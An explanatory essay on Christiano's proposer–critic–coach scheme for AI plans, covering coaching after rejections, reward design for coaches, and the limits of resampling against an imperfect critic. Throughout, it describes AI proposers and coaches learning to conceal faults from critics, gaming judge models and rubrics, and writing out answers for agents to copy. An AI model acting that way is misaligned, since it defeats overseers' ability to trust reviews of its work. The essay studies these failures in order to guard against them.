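# Coaching AI proposers to revise rejected plans, and the risk that they learn to evade the critic

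## The three-team proposal: proposers, a critic and a coach

People who ask an AI system for a plan can have a second system look for faults in it before anyone acts on it. The first system, which writes and revises the plan, is the proposer, and the second is the critic. The approver is the person or body that accepts or rejects the plan after hearing the critic. Some schemes add a coach, a stronger team that helps the proposer improve its plan before submission or after a rejection. A plan is sound if carrying it out would do what the approver wants, regardless of what the critic says about it. Coaching should increase the number of sound plans, but it could also produce plans that are no sounder than before and only harder for the critic to fault.

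The scheme comes from *Adversarial collaboration*, a short essay that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published on Medium, in *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*. "AI control" meant, roughly, the problem of getting an AI to do what its makers want. Christiano wrote the essay in 2014 at the latest, because he lists it as "older" in *Recent AI safety work*, which LessWrong's archive dates to 30 December 2014. He described the group of ideas it belongs to as interesting but still some way from being useful. Nobody appears to have run an experiment with all three of his teams since then, so the evidence on coaching comes from closely related schemes.

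Scientists also use "adversarial collaboration" for Daniel Kahneman's method, in which two researchers with competing hypotheses run a joint project to settle their disagreement. LessWrong's *adversarial collaboration dispute protocol* describes this method, and *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) uses the term in the same sense. Kahneman's adversaries design a study together, whereas Christiano's teams work for a reward and, he assumes, care about little else.

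### Work that nobody can grade

Christiano asks the reader to imagine an employer whose staff are much smarter than the employer. The employer can still easily get some kinds of work from them. For example, if the employer wants a good layout for a chip's components and can measure how good a layout is, the staff can submit layouts, and the employer can test them and pay a bonus for the best ones without having to understand why they work.

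Now suppose the task is to design an AI that is smarter than any of them and will act in the world on its own. The employer can build whatever the staff propose and test it in many environments, but even then cannot grade the work, because the tests cannot distinguish an AI that shares the employer's values from one that shares the staff's. An AI with the employer's values will behave well. One with the staff's values will also behave well for as long as the employer is watching, because that earns the staff their bonus.

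The remaining option is to pay only for proposals that the employer can understand and see are good. This has some hope of working, since people often recognize good ideas they could never have come up with. But it directs the staff's talent towards persuasion. Even if the employer removed every other incentive, Christiano would still worry that most compelling ideas are not good, and that the problem gets worse as ideas become more complicated and leave more room for subtle faults. The employer could raise the standard until only good ideas meet it, but the vigilance this requires might take more effort than inventing the idea would have.

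### An opponent for the proposer

He proposes adding a second team. Team A, the proposer, tries to provide an idea the employer thinks is good. Team B, the critic, tries to convince the employer that it isn't. He thinks this could help even where a clear measure of performance exists, because Team B can point out side effects and attempts to game the measure.

For example, a hospital wants to move its patient records to a new system. The proposer plans to copy the records over a weekend, switch systems on Sunday night, and fall back on a backup of the old database if something breaks. The critic points out that nobody has ever restored that backup, so it may be incomplete or unreadable, and the hospital would only find out on the night it needed the records. The approver had not questioned the backup when first reading the plan, but rejects the plan after reading the critic's objection.

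Christiano wants B to be smarter than A, know more and have more time to think. How large the advantage should be depends on how harmful delay is compared with accepting a bad idea, and he hopes that a good enough idea will look good however clever its critic is. He would also like B to know everything A knows and to listen in on as much of A's thinking as possible, so that A would find it very hard to mislead anyone on purpose. Human teams can do this only in part, but two AI systems might literally share a mental state. In the hospital, a critic with access to the proposer's working notes might discover that the proposer had considered testing the backup and dropped the test to save a day.

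A critic this strong can nearly always find some way in which a plan falls short of the best possible one. Because B is rewarded for winning, it will use whatever works, including frightening the approver or insisting that a fault is grave but too subtle to explain. Christiano suggests holding several rounds in which A may defend or change its idea, and requiring B to find significant faults, so that the employer eventually accepts a plan with only minor ones. Some outcomes can count as a tie, in which the employer doesn't use the idea but B still gets no reward. The teams might also collude. B might go easy on an idea it would like to see adopted, and A, knowing this, might write plans to suit B. To prevent this, Christiano would make the rewards large enough that both teams care far more about winning than about which ideas the employer adopts.

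Part of this design appears in a later, better-known proposal, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). It addresses the same problem, that a task can be too complicated for a human to judge directly. It proposes training two agents to argue in short statements before a human, who decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The debate has a judge and two opposed sides but no coach.

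### What the proposer earns its reward for

For an AI system, a reward is a number that scores its output. In reinforcement learning (RL), training changes the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Best-of-N generates N candidates and selects the one with the highest score, without changing the model. Both methods depend on the score, which exposes them to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what people wanted it to measure once it becomes a target. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) mentions a typical failure, in which an agent exploits a bug in its training simulator. A similar failure is possible with a critic, because its verdict is also a score that a proposer can aim at.

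Christiano considers two extreme ways of paying A. If the employer pays for a plan that sounds good, A has no reason to fix faults that are hard to spot, and the employer should expect many rounds of attractive plans that B then shows to be flawed. If the employer pays only for a plan that survives B's scrutiny, A has a reason to look for the untested backup before B does, but also a reason to write the plan so that B cannot explain what is wrong with it.

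Christiano prefers paying for plans that sound good, if that works, because of what the employer can conclude when B finds nothing. If A wrote its plan without B in mind, B's failure to find a hole is decent evidence that there is no hole, or at least no large one. If A designed the plan to get past B, the same failure is weaker evidence, since A may have succeeded in getting a flawed plan past B. Christiano considers the second case "slightly" less comforting, which seems about right for a team of people writing one plan but optimistic for a model trained against the same critic many thousands of times.

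Paying for good-sounding plans has a limit as well. The employer can repeat the exercise, growing more alert to A's kind of mistake each round, but Christiano expects this to eventually run into "overfitting". In statistics, a model overfits when it is tuned so closely to one sample that it picks up the sample's accidents along with its real pattern. Something similar happens when an employer keeps asking for plans until B, the critic, fails to object, which amounts to best-of-N with the critic as the score. After enough rounds, the plan that gets through may have a kind of fault that B regularly misses, even if no one on team A intended this.

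### Two jobs for team C

Neither payment rule gives the employer both a proposer with a reason to fix hidden faults and a critic whose approval is still informative. Christiano tries to get both by adding team C, which is better equipped than A or B, and he suggests two possible roles for it.

In one version, C looks for further faults in plans that have already survived B. A writes its plans to survive B, which gives it a reason to test the backup. A gains nothing if a plan also survives C, so it has no reason to write for C, and C's verdict keeps its value as evidence. C's position is roughly that of an auditor that examines plans the critic has passed and whose findings neither reward nor train the proposer.

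In the other version, C is a coach. A goes back to writing superficially plausible plans without considering B. C advises A before it submits anything, to minimize the chance that the employer accepts a bad plan by mistake. C receives a penalty whenever the employer accepts one of A's plans and B's criticism later overturns it. This gives the incentive to fix hidden faults to C instead of A, and C is the team best able to find them. At the hospital, C would read the draft, ask whether anyone had restored the backup, and have the proposer try it before the approver saw the plan. Because the penalty depends on B's criticism, C receives none for a fault that B never finds.

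Christiano presents the late examiner and the coach as alternatives and does not discuss a team that does both jobs. The examiner withholds what it knows from A until A's plan is final, while the coach's job is to share what it knows with A. If the coach later examined A's plan, it would be looking for faults it had already missed.

### Coaching after a rejection

In the essay, coaching happens before the proposer submits a plan. Coaching a proposer after the approver has rejected its plan is a variant of the same job, except that the coach and the proposer have now seen the critic's objection. They know what the critic noticed and can make a fair guess at what it overlooked.

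This variant conflicts with a rule in Christiano's essay that the employer should use independent teams when there are to be several rounds of back-and-forth. Once B has shot down a team's original plan, that team should have no way to earn more, and a new team, A′, should replace it. Christiano gives little argument for this. Presumably a team with a paid second try loses little by submitting a careless first plan, and it returns knowing more about B. The rule is in some tension with his suggestion that A may change its idea between rounds to deal with criticism. One could let A revise while the approver is still deliberating and bring in A′ once the approver has refused, though Christiano does not make that distinction himself. Replacing teams doesn't fully solve the problem either, since with enough new teams a faulty plan will eventually get through by luck.

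A proposer revising the hospital's rejected plan could repair the fault or conceal it. To repair it, the proposer has the technicians restore the backup onto a spare machine and compare it with the live records. They find that the scanned documents are missing and correct the backup, and the new plan forbids the switch until a full restore has succeeded. A concealment leaves the fault in place but stops the critic from finding or explaining it. For example, the new plan might say that recovery will follow the hospital's established continuity procedures. That is true and sounds more thorough than the original, but the procedures rely on the same backup, which nobody has restored yet. The hospital is equally exposed whether the proposer meant to hide the fault or only replaced a sentence that drew an objection with one that reads better.

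*ARIS* (2026) describes a working system for automated research that uses a loop of revision and resubmission. An "executor" produces code, an experiment design or a section of a manuscript. A reviewer, preferably from a different model family, scores the work against a rubric and lists things to fix. The executor addresses the list and the reviewer checks the work again. By default, the loop stops when the score exceeds 6 out of 10 and no critical item remains open, or after four rounds. The reviewer therefore acts as both critic and coach, and the same executor continues throughout, whereas Christiano would have used a new one.

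Two design choices in *ARIS* are relevant to concealment. The reviewer reads the files itself, because if it relied on the executor's summary, it would be judging the executor's framing. The user can also choose whether the reviewer starts afresh each round, which guards against confirmation bias, or remembers earlier rounds and checks whether the executor has addressed its objections. In the hospital example, a fresh critic could see nothing odd in the sentence about continuity procedures, whereas a critic that remembered its own objection would ask what had happened to the restore test.

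Christiano ends by listing supplements to the scheme. The employer could ask smart employees how to get information out of smart employees, hire people only as clever as the job requires, or restrict proposals to kinds that are easy to understand. It could also favour plans that make their own merit easier to verify, or withhold the reward until it has seen the idea tried in practice, with B helping to design the tests. The hospital can use the last two fairly easily. Restoring the backup provides ground truth, an independent check of whether the plan is right, and exposes the concealment however the plan has been revised. The employer who commissioned an AI has no such test, because the AI can behave well in every trial and still have the wrong values.

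## What the coach is rewarded for

Christiano's coach works for a reward, as the other teams do, so what it teaches the proposer depends on how the employer measures good coaching. The employer could reward the coach when the critic approves the plan, penalize it when the critic later overturns an accepted plan, ask a judge whether the advice helped, or compare the final result with ground truth. Christiano proposed only the penalty. The other measures come from experiments with language models, in papers that usually call the advising system a "critic", a "verifier" or an "advisor". Such a system acts as a coach whenever a proposer uses its advice to revise.

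### Approval by the critic

Under this rule, the employer shows the critic the coached plan and rewards the coach if the critic passes it. The coach does best by giving whatever advice makes the plan most likely to pass, so it has the same mixed incentive as a proposer rewarded for surviving scrutiny. Having the proposer test the backup earns the reward, but so does suggesting a vaguer sentence that the critic accepts, and the test takes a weekend while the rewording takes a minute.

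*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a similar case in self-improving agents. An optimizer rewrote another model's instructions, and a judge model scored the explanations that the other model gave. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain keywords, so the optimizer had the model open every explanation with stock phrases full of them. The scores rose, but the explanations contained nothing new. The judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories its developers used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories. A critic that does well on a small sample can still have many blind spots.

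A judge with no reference answer is especially likely to accept wrong answers. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports a false-positive rate of 0.719 for such a judge, which fell to 0.012 when the judge had to commit to its own answer first. This remedy requires a judge that can work out the answer, which Christiano's employer can't do.

Even without any training, scores can rise while quality does not. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026), a model revised its solutions to hard maths problems on the advice of an untrained verifier. Over successive rounds, the verifier's scores rose while accuracy stagnated.

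### A penalty for plans the critic later overturns

The penalty in *Adversarial collaboration* depends on the critic's success, not the quality of the plan. The coach is therefore not penalized for faults the critic misses, but is penalized in full when a persuasive critic overturns a good plan.

The coach does best by never triggering the penalty. It avoids the penalty if the fault is repaired, if the critic never finds the fault, or if the plans are so unappealing that the employer accepts none of them. The reward is the same in all three cases, so the coach's choice depends on how hard each one is to achieve.

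As an illustration, suppose the penalty is 1, and that helping with a repair takes the coach 0.3 in effort while helping with a concealment takes 0.1. The critic would overturn the hospital's plan with probability 0.6 as drafted, 0.15 after the concealment and 0 after the repair.

| What the coach brings about | Cost of the work | Chance that the critic overturns the accepted plan | Expected loss |
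|---|---|---|---|
| The fault stays as it is | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Repair | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Concealment | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| The employer refuses the plan | about 0 | none | about 0 |

Repair lowers the reward by 0.3 whatever the critic does. Concealment lowers it by 0.1, plus a penalty of 1 if it is discovered later, which happens with probability *p*. Concealment therefore has the higher expected reward when 0.1 + *p* < 0.3, or *p* < 0.2. More generally, if repair lowers the reward by *R*, concealment lowers it by *K* and the penalty is *L*, concealment has the higher expected reward when *p* < (*R* − *K*)/*L*.

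At *p* = 0.15 the coach conceals the fault, and the employer would have been better off with no coach. Nobody has restored the backup, but coaching has raised the plan's chance of getting past the critic from 40% to 85%.

The threshold applies to each fault separately. If a plan has several faults, a coach that follows this reward would have the proposer repair the ones the critic is likely to find and conceal or ignore the rest. The employer would see the critic overturn fewer plans and might reasonably conclude that coaching works. That would be partly right, since the proposer did repair some faults, but most of the remaining faults would be of kinds the critic misses.

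The coach doesn't need to intend any of this. If it shares a blind spot with the critic, it will unknowingly leave the fault in place and get no feedback about it. The coach could also learn to conceal faults even if training doesn't penalize effort. In RL a model can only learn from what it produces, and the coach probably produces a smoother sentence far more often than a restore test with all the changes to the plan that follow from it. It would then learn concealment first.

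Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 lowers the threshold from 0.2 to 0.02, which deters any concealment that the critic has a modest chance of exposing. It doesn't deter concealment in a complete blind spot, where *p* is 0. It also makes honest coaching less rewarding. If a persuasive critic overturns even 5% of properly repaired plans, a repair lowers the coach's expected reward by 0.8 instead of 0.3.

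That would push the coach further towards the last row of the table, which is already its best option. The coach gains nothing from an accepted plan when it only has a penalty to avoid, so the obvious correction is a bonus for accepted plans that stand. With a bonus of 0.5, which the coach forfeits if the critic overturns the plan, repair is worth 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 to the coach. Concealment is worth 0.85 × 0.5 − 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.175, and a refused plan is worth nothing. Repair is now slightly better for the coach, and the threshold for *p* has dropped to about 0.13. But if the coach may keep the bonus after the critic overturns the plan, concealment is worth 0.25 and is again better than repair.

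The proposer also limits the coach's options. In Christiano's version, the proposer is rewarded for plans that sound good, so it has no reason to take advice that gets them refused, but good reason to take advice on hiding faults, since this takes little effort and keeps the plan attractive. Christiano doesn't discuss whether the proposer may ignore the coach. If it may, its incentives guard against needless refusals but not against hidden faults.

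It also matters a lot how long the employer keeps the case open. If the critic can reopen it after the weekend of the switch, *p* also covers faults that come to light in practice. The benefit is limited, because the hospital needs its backup only if the switch goes wrong. A plan with a useless backup would usually go smoothly, and the coach would lose nothing. Penalties based on an auditor's findings could raise *p* for faults that neither the critic nor ordinary experience reveals.

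### A judge's opinion of the advice

Approval and penalty both depend on what happens to the plan, even if the coach had little influence on it. A strong proposer may improve a plan while ignoring its coach, and good advice may fail because the proposer can't carry it out. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, try to give the coach credit only for what its advice achieved. They work on creative writing and research reports, which have no answer key.

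The judge is a language model that reads the task, the draft, the advice and the revision. It rates whether the advice is valid (true to the draft, specific, important and actionable), whether the proposer followed it, whether the revision improved on the point in question, and whether everything stayed faithful to the task. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, the Targeted Actionable Improvement Score (TAIScore), which becomes the coach's reward. In training, the coach writes four different pieces of advice on the same draft, and the proposer revises the draft under each. Advice that scores above its group's average becomes more likely.

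Kim and colleagues designed the reward this way after a comparison on 1,000 tasks from WritingBench, a benchmark for generative writing. When they replaced an 8-billion-parameter coach with one of 32 or 70 billion parameters and kept the draft and the proposer fixed, a judge rated the advice 0.10 to 0.33 points higher on a ten-point scale, but the text improved by only 0.02 to 0.15 points more. Using a larger proposer with the same draft and advice added 0.31 to 0.56 points.

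In one of their examples, about a martial-arts story, the smaller coach asked for local changes, such as adding a former rival, and the proposer made most of them. The larger coach asked for a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax and the ending. The judge rated the larger coach's advice higher, 9.00 to 8.33, but the proposer adopted only scattered pieces of it, and the rating for following the advice was 3.50, compared with 8.75 for the smaller coach. A coached planner could fail in the same way. A proposer that can't carry out a difficult repair may add text that resembles one, which would hide the fault even if no one intended it to.

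The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, as the proposer. It scored 72.33 on WritingBench to begin with. Kim and colleagues then trained it to prefer revised texts to its own first drafts, with different coaches supplying the advice behind the revisions:

| Coach | WritingBench score of the trained proposer |
|---|---|
| Untrained, 120 billion parameters | 75.41 |
| 8 billion parameters, rewarded for the quality of its advice alone | 75.18 |
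| 8 billion parameters, rewarded for the improvement in the text alone | 75.63 |
| 8 billion parameters, rewarded with TAIScore | 75.96 |
| The same, with coach and proposer trained in alternation for three rounds | 76.72 |

The small TAIScore coach beat the 120-billion-parameter one on all six measures, although a couple of the leads are smaller than the variation between runs. The differences between rewards are also modest. An untrained coach already produced most of the gain over 72.33, and rewarding the coach with TAIScore added a third of a point compared with rewarding it for improvement alone.

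A separate test gives better evidence that the content of the advice mattered. Before the proposer was trained, a second attempt raised the score by 0.97 with no advice, by 0.55 with advice the trained coach had written for a different text, and by 2.78 with advice written for the text being revised.

Models did nearly all of the scoring, both in the coach's training and on the benchmarks. Kim and colleagues had a model from another company rescore 800 revisions, and it agreed with the training judge on 77.9% of the pairs that both ranked. Two models can make the same mistakes, so this agreement only rules out errors specific to one of them. Three human readers also compared texts for 50 prompts without knowing which proposer wrote them. By majority vote, they preferred the TAIScore-trained proposer to the original one in 42 cases, and to the one trained with the large coach in 35 of 49.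 But a reader can prefer the better-written of two plans without noticing that its backup doesn't work.

A coach can earn this reward without making the plan sounder by pointing out only weaknesses that are real, visible and easy to fix. It might point out that the hospital's plan doesn't specify who will phone the wards on Sunday night. The proposer adds a name, and the judge can confirm that the gap was real and that filling it improved the plan on that point. The judge should mark the advice down as unimportant, but it can do that only if it sees that something more important was missing.

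*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found this pattern in models trained to satisfy a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model to the original. When judges of the same class compared the answers without the rubric, on scales from 1 to 7, they scored the trained model 1.07 points higher on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance and 1.02 lower on overall quality. Checking the criteria more strictly didn't prevent this, because the rubric left out the qualities that got worse.

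A judge's opinion can still be a useful training signal. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) trained small coaches to give strategic advice, using a stronger model as both teacher and judge. The coaches raised six coding agents' success rates by 5.6% to 16.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems where tests decide whether a fix works. Epoch AI, a research organization, rated that benchmark flawed in September 2026, so the exact size of the gain is doubtful, but advice that the judge liked did lead to more fixes that passed an independent check.

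### Coaches that keep learning

The best WritingBench result came from training the coach and proposer in alternation. The argument for alternating is that a proposer's faults change as it improves, and a coach that has stopped learning keeps warning about old ones. *No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang et al., 2026) tested this with agents that shop online, carry out household tasks, run simulated experiments and search for answers. The coach advises the agent on its first attempt, the agent tries again, and the coach earns a reward for the rise in score. With a 4-billion-parameter model, training the coach and agent together averaged 77.85 across the four environments, compared with 70.57 for ordinary RL without a coach.

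Freezing the coach while leaving everything else unchanged lowered scores in all four environments. In the simulated experiments, the agent's score dropped from 82.88 to 68.58, well below the 79.14 it reached with no coach. Outdated advice can evidently do harm, perhaps because the agent follows it too faithfully.

Li and colleagues' reward formula gives extra weight to gains near the top of the scale. If a score between 0 and 1 rises from *s* to *s′*, the coach receives ln[(1.1 − *s*)/(1.1 − *s′*)]. Going from 0.10 to 0.15 earns about 0.05, while going from 0.90 to 0.95 earns about 0.29. This is meant to make the coach look for subtle faults in nearly correct work, which seems sensible if the score is reliable. If it isn't, the last few points may be the ones most likely to come from the scorer's mistakes, and the formula rewards them most. They acknowledge the general problem that the coach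 and agent learn from the same scorer, so if it is biased, the coach may pursue "evaluator artifacts" and the agent may pick up the same fault.

### A match with ground truth

When an independent check exists, developers can reward the coach if the final result is right, without relying on anyone's opinion. *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025) does this with a small coach that writes advice for a larger model whose inner workings it can't access or change. The coach learns by RL from the score of the larger model's output.

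Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, apply the same reward partway through a task. They stop an agent at a random step, have the coach write 16 pieces of advice, and let the agent continue from that point separately with each one. The coach is rewarded only for the agent's success at the end, and only the coach is trained. On MuSiQue, whose questions require evidence from several passages, a 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded 21.56% of the time alone, 23.25% with the coach before training, and 46.88% with the trained coach. The trained coach also raised the success rates of three other models by 9 to 13 percentage points when the passages were supplied, and by 1 to 6 points when the agent had to search Wikipedia.

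On step-by-step maths, the same reward had a different effect. After a few hundred training steps, the coach increasingly wrote out solutions for the agent to copy. This is the best strategy under the rule, because the agent may still make a mistake after a hint, while a correct solution that it always copies earns the maximum reward every time. The answers are right, which may satisfy someone who only wants answers, but the agent hasn't learned to produce better work.

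It would be a more serious problem in Christiano's scheme, where the coach is the strongest team. If the coach writes the plan and the proposer merely submits it, the critic is examining the work of a stronger team.

One way to discourage a coach from giving too much away is to withhold the reward when it does. In *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026), which trains tutors, a judge rejects a session if the tutor gives the final answer before the student does, names the key method before the student has attempted anything, or lays out the whole solution and leaves only the arithmetic. These hints count even when phrased as questions. The judge votes three times, and the majority decides. But the judge is also a model, and its verdicts are a matter of opinion, so relying on it brings back some of the difficulty that ground truth had removed. Another precaution is to keep the answer from the coach.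 *SocraticPO* (2026) found that a teacher with access to the correct answer often made the student worse, since it could leak specific hints even when told not to, and could work backwards from the answer instead of diagnosing the student's mistake. When the teacher avoided these problems, access to the answer could help.

The check itself may be incomplete. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studied tasks that ask a model to infer a general rule from examples. Models could pass the automatic check without inferring a rule, by relying on facts about individual cases. A reward for passing tests covers only what the tests cover, and a coach has the same reason to hide faults outside them as to hide faults from a critic.

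### Better first attempts without the verifier

In their experiment, Wu and Raghunathan instead use ground truth to reward the proposer for correct answers, and they keep the coach fixed. Their coach is a verifier that accepts or rejects a solution and explains what is wrong with it, so it is also the critic.

They first had to train the verifier to find errors. A model that can't find the flaw in a plausible solution on its own can often find it by comparing the solution with a correct one. So they gave one copy of the model the reference solution and trained a second copy, without the reference, to give the same feedback. They also rewarded the second copy for correct verdicts. In a test where the proposer was always told correctly whether its answer was right, feedback from an untrained verifier raised accuracy on the "hard" problems by 5.2 percentage points compared with only telling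 the proposer that it had failed. Feedback from the trained verifier raised accuracy by another 3.2 points.

Then they froze the verifier and trained the proposer in a loop with it. The proposer solved a problem, received feedback and revised its solution, sometimes over several rounds. Its reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. A wrong answer that the verifier accepted would have ended the loop but earned no reward.

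The training also improved first attempts when the proposer was tested without the verifier. The proposer had already stopped improving under ordinary RL. Training in the loop then raised its first-attempt success rate from 10.7% to 14.7% on the "hardest" problems and from 36.7% to 47.7% on the "hard" ones, while the same number of additional steps of ordinary RL gave no gain. This is good evidence that coaching can make a proposer better at the task itself, because a proposer that had only learned to satisfy the verifier would gain nothing when tested alone against an answer key.

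Most of the improvement in first attempts seems to have come from practice at revising, with a reward for being right, rather than from the quality of the coach. When the proposer gave itself feedback, its first-attempt accuracy over both groups of problems rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, compared with 31.2% with the trained verifier. The trained verifier made more difference when it was also used at test time, where accuracy after 20 rounds was 43.3% with it and 39.4% without it.

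### Why plans seldom come with an answer key

Maths problems have known answers, and thousands of attempts at them can be scored with little effort. Polezhaev and colleagues trained their coach for about 2,000 steps before it stopped improving, and they had to return the environment to the same state before trying each piece of advice. A hospital will switch its records only once, so it can't repeat the switch 16 times from the same Sunday night to see which advice works best. The result will also be weak evidence about the plan, because a bad plan may succeed by luck and a good one may fail for unforeseeable reasons.

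The results of many plans also arrive too late to train anyone, or only after irreversible harm. People may disagree about whether a reorganization or a public policy succeeded even when they agree on what happened. With a commission like Christiano's AI, even waiting doesn't help. Wu and Raghunathan leave open whether their method extends to open-ended reasoning.

Parts of a plan often have a ground truth. The hospital could reward the coach according to the result of the restore test, and the coach would then make sure the backup works. The hospital would still depend on somebody's opinion about the staffing, the timing and when to abandon the switch.

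## Repair, resampling and concealment: how a rejected plan becomes an approved one

After a rejection, a proposer can get a plan approved in three ways. It can repair the fault, as the hospital does when its technicians restore the backup and correct it. It can conceal the fault, for example by writing the sentence about continuity procedures. Or it can drop the plan and draw a new one, which researchers call resampling. A new plan for the hospital might keep the old system running for a month and move one ward at a time, so that nobody needs the backup. The new plan can have faults of its own, and the critic may miss them.

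How much the critic's approval is worth depends on whether the proposer repaired the plan, resampled it or concealed its flaws. Resampling is the easiest to analyse because, with a few assumptions, its effect can be calculated with arithmetic.

### Discarding failures compared with training on the test

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a post about using imperfect tests in training, retells an example that Matt MacDermott published in March 2025. A developer has a list of ideas for training an AI, and 10% of them produce a good AI, meaning one with the values the developer wants. The developer also has a test that correctly classifies 90% of good AIs and 90% of bad ones. Out of 100 AIs, the test passes 9 of the 10 good ones and 9 of the 90 bad ones, so an AI that passes has a 50% chance of being good. If the developer discards every AI that fails and tries another idea at random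 until one passes, the chance is still 50%.

MacDermott then assumes that the test is easy to get around, because every bad AI that fails it is only a small change away from a bad AI that passes. If the developer penalizes failing the test during training, training can make that small change and leave the bad values alone. Nearly every AI then passes, and about 10% of them are good, the same share as at the start.

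The 50% figure follows from Bayes' theorem if the draws are independent. MacDermott offers the 10% figure only as an intuition about where training would end up. Training on an imperfect signal can still help, and *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu, De Souza and colleagues, 2025) gives sufficient conditions under which it provably does.

For plans, the assumption about small changes seems quite plausible, since rewording the hospital's plan takes so much less work than testing the backup.

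Redrawing has a limit too, which Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, expresses as a formula. The proposer draws *N* candidates, and the approver picks at random from those the critic passes. If each candidate is both sound and passed with probability *a*, and passed at all with probability *s*, the chance of ending up with a sound one is

(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

In MacDermott's example *a* is 0.09 and *s* is 0.18. The chance of ending up with an approved plan that is sound is 9% with one draw and 43% with ten, and it never exceeds 50% however many draws the employer makes. More draws make it more likely that some plan passes, but a plan that passes is no more likely to be sound. With a poor critic the limit is very low. If 1% of plans are sound and the critic passes sound plans only twice as often as unsound ones, about 2% of approved plans are sound.

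### Training can improve what the test has to judge

A published reply to MacDermott accepts the arithmetic and objects to the conclusion that training on a test is always worse. It puts Bayes' theorem in terms of odds. Applied to plans, the formula is

odds that an approved plan is sound = (pass rate of sound plans ÷ pass rate of unsound plans) × odds that a plan is sound before the test.

MacDermott's numbers give (0.9 ÷ 0.1) × (1/9) = 1, or even odds that a plan that passes is sound. Training on the test probably makes it less informative, which lowers the first factor, but may also make more of the plans sound, which raises the second. Suppose that after training, unsound plans pass 30% of the time instead of 10%. The first factor drops from 9 to 3, and training still improves the odds if it raises the proportion of sound plans from 10% to anything above 25%. If the test becomes useless,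 training has to raise that proportion above 50%.

The dispute is therefore about how much training changes each factor, which the formula doesn't show. The reply suggests that a test may do the most good early in training, while the model is still too weak to get around it. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* adds that developers already train models on imperfect tests, such as whether a judge likes an answer, and argues that the resulting models are fairly well aligned in important ways. This is some evidence that the second factor can rise a lot, though people disagree about how well aligned those models are.

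The reply also recommends using failed attempts to identify bad ideas and drop them, instead of drawing again from the same list. A proposer could do the same if the critic kept rejecting its plans for relying on untested backups.

### Attempts that fail together

The 50% figure assumes that the attempts are independent. According to the reply to MacDermott, this is very unrealistic for alignment ideas, because mostly the same people come up with them and they may all fail for the same reason. Plans from a single proposer probably have even more in common.

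Suppose that the 10% average covers two equally common kinds of task, one where 20% of the proposer's plans are sound and one where none are. The critic is still right 90% of the time. If the first plan passes, it has a 50% chance of being sound. That chance falls to 34% for a plan that passes after five rejections, and to 19% after ten. A long run of rejections suggests that the proposer can't do the task, in which case a plan can pass only if the critic makes a mistake.

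Two papers on language models reason similarly about resampling. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models it with a mixture of easy and hard tasks and a verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers and sometimes rejects right ones. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) notes that the chance that a passing answer is wrong formally depends on the model's ability and the verifier's error rate, not on the number of samples, but that heavy sampling lets through answers with very low pass rates, which a smaller sample would have left out.

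Iyengar measured how often repeated attempts fail on the same problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, has an average success rate of 27% on a set of 128 maths problems. If all the problems were equally hard for it, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. The success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on these problems have a correlation of 0.80, so mixing the two models gained only 1.6 percentage points, where independent failures would have given 5. Christiano's rule of bringing in a new team after a rejection has the same weakness if the new team finds the same tasks hard.

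### Whether revising beats starting again

Sampling a new plan takes little compute and needs no coach, so coaching should be compared with it. Many experiments instead compare revision with making no second attempt, so some of the apparent benefit of feedback comes simply from trying again.

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, separated repair from resampling, using small models that write short programs. When a program failed its tests, the model had up to eight retries, in which it either started again from the original request or saw its failed program, with varying amounts of help. The table gives the percentage of 378 tasks solved by the end.

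| What the model saw on each retry | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original request | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Its failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Its failed program and the test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the failure first | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

The smallest model scored 12.2 points higher with feedback than with a single attempt, but 6.1 points lower than when it started afresh. At 7 billion parameters, the differences could be due to chance. Verma attributes the smallest model's loss to anchoring. Models that saw their failed program returned a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they started afresh.

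*Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) did not establish an advantage for repair in formal theorem proving, where a proof checker supplies the feedback. Its experiment with repeated repairs used only 11 problems for one of the models, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Repair also required much more input, because each attempt included the history of the earlier ones. With that model, a repair attempt took about 9,100 input tokens on average, compared with 115 for a fresh draw.

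Stronger models seem to benefit more from revising. In *Solvita* (2026), GPT-5.4 solved 82.42% of one set of competitive programming problems when it patched its drafts and 75.76% when it rewrote the whole program, with at most eight rounds for each method. On another set the figures were 49.25% and 41.25%. This fits a trend in Verma's data, where seeing a failed program did less harm as the model's first attempts got better, although rewriting within such a loop isn't quite the same as Verma's fresh draw. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) also found that repair matched or beat redrawing for the three strongest of four models, although the two methods used different sampling settings.

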